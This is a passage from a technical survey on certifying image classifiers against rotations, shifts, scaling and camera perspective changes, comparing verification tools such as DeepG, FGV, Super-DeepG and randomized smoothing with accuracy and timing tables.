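| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9θ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Shifted line, 0.97 − 0.9θ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The fitted line touches the values at 0.1 and 0.7 and is below the others. But the line is invalid at angle 0, where its height is 1.07, because no pixel value exceeds 1. The search in step 2 finds an error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 gives the valid bound 0.97 − 0.9θ.

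The choice of samples affects only how tight the bounds are, because step 2 covers every angle in between. The same reasoning can certify a margin between point checks, but it is much easier to use here because the limit L concerns the rotation formula rather than a network with many layers. The program finds L by applying interval arithmetic to the formula's derivative.

A few samples are usually enough. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified 96.5% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and computed the bounds in 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it certified 98.2% but took 46 seconds. Loosening the tolerance to 0.1 with 100 samples reduced the share certified to 54.8%.

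In the original experiments, DeepG's bounds allowed far more images to be certified than interval bounds did. For a digit classifier and rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images. With interval bounds on each pixel and the same division of the angles, DeepPoly certified 7.1%. For small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% and DeepPoly with interval bounds certified 28.4%. Random rotations changed the predicted label of another 10.8% of these photographs, so DeepG left 1.4% undecided.

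The training method also affects how many images a verifier can certify. Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in six ways and tried to certify it for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. DeepG certified 12% of the images with ordinary training, 46.5% when the training images were randomly shifted, and 77% when training also included adversarial examples. Accuracy on unshifted digits was close to 99% in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to the certification rate.

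On larger networks, the verifier takes most of the time. For a residual network with 558,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, computing the bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and running the verifier, DeepPoly, took about 1,650 seconds. DeepPoly certified 82.2% of the correctly classified images, but the network classified only 40.2% of unrotated images correctly.

### Bounding each operation separately

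DeepG treats the whole calculation of a pixel as one function. Semantify-NN, a tool that Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, instead bounds every sine, product and maximum in the formula separately. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Semantify-NN builds the transformation into the network with the angle as a parameter, so that existing verifiers for balls can handle it. This is convenient, but each operation adds some imprecision.

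For example, one pixel has the position u′ = cos θ + sin θ. For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the true range of u′ is 1 to 1.414. Interval arithmetic bounds the cosine and sine separately, each between 0 and 1, so it returns a range of 0 to 2. The interpolation then has to allow for cells that the pixel never enters.

Linear bounds for each operation are better than intervals but still much looser than DeepG's. Balunović and colleagues wrote such bounds for every addition and multiplication in the formula and compared the share of images that each method certified:

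| Change | Intervals | Linear bounds per operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Splitting the range of angles reduces some of the imprecision. In their early rotation certificates, Singh and colleagues split the range into n intervals and each interval into m parts. They computed a box for every part and joined each interval's m boxes into one, so the verifier had to run only n times. In the example with u′, splitting at 45 degrees and joining the results gives a range of 0.707 to 1.707, half as wide as before.

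Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, take this much further with their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). It uses only interval arithmetic but cuts the range into thousands of tiny intervals and processes them on a graphics card. FGV is fast because the interpolation weights depend on the angle and the size of the picture but not on its pixel values. It can therefore compute them once for each interval and reuse them for every picture in the data set. It also stores only the nonzero weights, typically less than 1% of the total.

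FGV is fast enough to use during training. For each batch of training images, the program picks a random angle, computes bounds for every image over a small interval around that angle, and trains the network to give the right labels even for the worst scores within these bounds. Of all 10,000 test digits, a network trained this way classified 99.1% correctly, and FGV certified 94.2% for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

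Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a steering angle from road images and bounded its output for rotations of up to 2 degrees. After ordinary training, the bounds spanned all 180 degrees of possible steering angles, so they ruled out none. After training with FGV, the bounds were 5.43 degrees apart on average, and the network's average error on unrotated images fell from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, lowered the error more, to 4.85 degrees, but the bounds still spanned 178 degrees.

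The speed depends on this training. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran FGV on a CIFAR-10 network that Balunović and colleagues had trained. FGV certified 6% of the images with intervals of 0.002 degrees and 23% with intervals of 0.00002 degrees. The share stayed at 23% with intervals of 0.000002 degrees, although the time per image rose to 443 seconds. DeepG certified 65% of the same images.

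In exact arithmetic, the share could not stay at 23% forever, because interval bounds approach the true outputs as the intervals shrink. Rounding may explain why the share stopped changing. An interval of 0.000002 degrees is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians wide, and the cosines of its two ends are almost indistinguishable in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Several lines per pixel

A single pair of lines fits a strongly curved path badly, so Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side, usually two. The lower bound at each angle is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines.

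To find the lines, the program splits the range of angles into parts and fits one line to the samples in each part. Every line must also stay on the correct side of the samples in all the other parts. The program then bounds the error and shifts the lines, as in DeepG. The verifier runs only once, on the whole range of angles.

The table shows how much this helps for the curve cos θ between 0 and 90 degrees. It gives the area between the lower and upper bounds, with θ in radians.

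| Bounds | Area |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.571 |
| One line on each side | 0.325 |
| One lower line and two upper lines | 0.240 |
| Smallest convex region | 0.215 |

One lower line is enough here because the straight line between the curve's ends is the best convex lower bound. More upper lines bring the area closer to 0.215 but never below it, since the region stays convex. To get a tighter enclosure, a program has to cut the range of angles.

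Batten and colleagues compared one and two lines on each side with the same verifier, without splitting the range. For a small convolutional network, using two lines instead of one raised the share of certified digits from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. The verifier was also faster with two lines, because the tighter bounds let it reach a proof sooner.

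The advantage was much smaller when they cut the range first, as one would expect, since a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight and one line fits it well. On the 30-degree digit benchmark from the DeepG paper, they certified 92.9% with two lines and 90.8% with one, compared with DeepG's 87.8%. More than half of the improvement over DeepG therefore came from other differences, mainly a more precise verifier.

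### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG but replaces both of DeepG's slow searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula finds the fitted line without a linear-programming solver. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise the program could raise it and bring it closer to all of them. For each sample, the program considers the lines that pass through it and never rise above the other samples. The best of these has either the largest or the smallest permitted slope, so the program needs to check only two lines per sample.

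In DeepG's example, the slopes from the value at 0.1 to the other four values are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the value at 0.1 can stay at or below the other four values only if its slope is −0.9 or steeper. A slope of −0.9 gives 1.07 − 0.9θ, the line that DeepG found. The program does this for every sample and keeps the best valid line.

The second formula replaces the repeated splitting in step 2. Super-DeepG cuts the interval into N equal parts from the start, computes the error at every midpoint, and adds L times half the width of a part. To keep this extra term below a tolerance ε, N has to be at least

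L · (width of the interval) / (2ε).

For digits, Cohen and colleagues used L = 29 per radian. With that value, a 1-degree interval must be split into about 250 parts to meet a tolerance of 0.001. DeepG would often need fewer parts, because it splits only where the error may be large, but a graphics card can process all 250 at once.

### Certified accuracy and time

The table shows rotation results from Cohen and colleagues. They measured all of them except the one for the piecewise linear method, which they took from Batten and colleagues. Each tool cuts the range of angles into pieces, and "interval" is the width of those pieces. "Correct" is the share of unrotated images that the network labels correctly.

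| Data and range | Training | Correct | Method | Interval | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | attacks and random rotations | 98% | DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| | | | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| | | | Piecewise linear | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| | | | FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| MNIST, ±30° | with FGV | 99.2% | FGV | 0.25° | 94.2% | 0.002 |
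| | | | Super-DeepG | 2° | 94.3% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | attacks and random rotations | 74% | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| | | | FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | with FGV | 80.5% | FGV | 0.0002° | 63.2% | 1.04 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 0.0125° | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | no special training for rotation | 59% | FGV | 0.0002° | 10% | 10 to 11 |
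| | | | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 18% | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | with FGV | 26.0% | FGV | 0.001° | 13.1% | 0.79 |
| | | | Super-DeepG | 0.08° | 13.0% | 1.28 |

Super-DeepG's reported speed-up of up to 526 times comes from the MNIST rows with intervals of 1 degree, where the time falls from 210.72 seconds with DeepG to 0.40 seconds. DeepG cannot use a graphics card, so it ran on a 20-core processor while Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card. Someone who owns both machines would benefit from the speed-up, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the formulas from that of the hardware.

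Yang and colleagues report an even larger speedup of about 42,600 times for FGV on the 30-degree rotations. FGV took 0.00045 seconds and DeepG took 19.12 seconds, but again the hardware differed, and so did the networks' training. Both groups ran DeepG on this benchmark at 86%, but Cohen and colleagues measured 48 seconds, which they attribute to a slower processor and their software container.

Some other differences in the settings affect the comparison:

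- **Which images count.** Balunović and colleagues leave out images that the network already gets wrong without rotation. Their 87.8% for MNIST is 86 out of 98 images, which the later papers report as 86% of 100.
- **How many images.** The networks trained with FGV were tested on 10,000 images and the others on 100. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images from the DeepG experiments, FGV certified 65%, compared with 63.2% of the full test set.
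- **Which verifier.** DeepG uses DeepPoly and Super-DeepG uses CROWN. Batten and colleagues use VENUS, which can be more precise because it treats the network's ReLUs exactly, but takes longer.
- **The width of the intervals.** Batten and colleagues describe their digit benchmark as ten subproblems of 3 degrees, which would cover only 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues list 6 degrees for the same result, which fits the full range from −30 to 30.

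The comparison on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, also depends on what the user needs. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images on a network that classifies 59% of unrotated images correctly. The network trained with FGV was certified on about 13% of the images and classifies only 26% of unrotated images correctly. Both certified shares are low, even though the range of angles is only 10 degrees wide.

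### Why shorter intervals help so much

The MNIST results show that shortening the intervals can help more than tightening the bounds. Shrinking DeepG's intervals from 6 degrees to 1 degree raises the share of images it certifies from 86% to 98%. The piecewise linear method fits each 6-degree interval more closely than DeepG but certifies only 91%. DeepG's 98% includes every image that the network labels correctly without rotation, so the network was robust on all of these images, and the failures with wider intervals came from loose bounds.

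Cutting the range into k intervals multiplies the number of verifier runs by k, but fewer neurons switch on or off within each interval, and the linear bounds become about k² times tighter where the curve is smooth. Around 45 degrees, for example, cos θ varies by about 0.012 over a 1-degree interval, while the best linear bounds are only 0.00003 apart.

Batten and colleagues argue against splitting the range into intervals because each extra run of a precise verifier can take minutes. Cohen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using a less precise verifier that runs on a graphics card. Their results are good evidence for splitting when there is only one parameter and each run takes a fraction of a second. For a large network that takes 1,650 seconds per image, tighter bounds on fewer intervals may still be better.

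Linear bounds also need far fewer intervals than boxes. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with FGV, FGV and Super-DeepG both certify about 63% in about one second, but FGV needs 100,000 intervals to cover the 20 degrees, while Super-DeepG needs 1,600.

### Several changes at once

A camera can tilt, shift and move closer at the same time. The images then form a surface or a higher-dimensional set instead of a curve. If we cut the range of each of d parameters into k parts, there are k^d combinations to verify.

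For example, Cohen and colleagues certified images of digits for shifts of up to one pixel horizontally and vertically. They cut each range into ten parts, which gives 100 combinations. Super-DeepG certified 98% of the images in 1.34 seconds each, while DeepG took 461 seconds.

Certifying over four parameters is much harder. If we cut the rotation range into 60 parts and the ranges for scaling, horizontal shifts and vertical shifts into 20 parts each, we get 60 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 480,000 combinations. Super-DeepG takes 0.40 seconds for 60 rotation intervals, so at the same speed it would need about 53 minutes for a single digit.

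The work within each combination grows too. In step 2, Super-DeepG checks N^d cells for every pixel. With N = 250, that is 250 cells for one parameter and about 3.9 billion for four. A smaller N reduces the number of cells but loosens the bounds.

The published experiments therefore combine several changes only over small ranges. Balunović and colleagues certified 34% of digits for scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees and small changes in contrast and brightness. Their random attack found no errors, so most of the remaining 66% are undecided. Yang and colleagues certified 92.6% for the same changes by training a network with FGV. This suggests using a network that is easy to certify can partly make up for the larger number of parameters.

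### Turning a camera

Rotating a picture in its own plane corresponds to rolling the camera around its line of sight. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the piecewise linear method to cameras that turn or move in other ways. A homography maps one view of a flat surface, such as a road sign, to another.

Suppose a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. A pixel on the horizontal line through the picture's centre, with a line of sight at an angle β from the camera's axis, now shows what was at β + ψ in the original view. The program finds this point at a distance of

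f · tan(β + ψ)

from the centre of the original picture, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For β = 20 degrees and a turn of 10 degrees, the distance grows from 0.364f to 0.577f. The program then interpolates between pixels as it does for a rotation.

The tangent grows without limit as β + ψ approaches 90 degrees, so no constant L exists for a range that includes this angle. In the formula for a general homography, the same problem appears as a division by zero. The method therefore works only if the chosen range avoids this problem, which does not restrict small turns.

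The formula is correct for any scene if the camera only turns. If the camera changes position, the formula is correct only for a flat surface, because in other scenes nearby objects shift in front of distant ones. A real camera also captures new scenery at the edge of the picture, where the formula has to fill in black or other invented content.

Durand and colleagues report that their program is up to 89% faster than earlier work, with bounds up to 7% tighter. They also found that some networks from the verification competition are systematically vulnerable to changes of perspective, and they applied the method to a network that decides whether a runway is visible.

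### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids enclosing the curve and can handle larger networks. TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, smooths the classifier much as LASSI does, by taking the most frequent label over many random changes to the input. It then certifies a range of settings over which this label cannot change. For rotation and scaling, TSS also has to bound the errors that interpolation introduces. The guarantee is again statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network. Yang and colleagues point out that such a classifier may have to run the network up to 10,000 times to label one image, which may be too slow for a system that steers a car. A network that DeepG or FGV certifies still runs only once per image.
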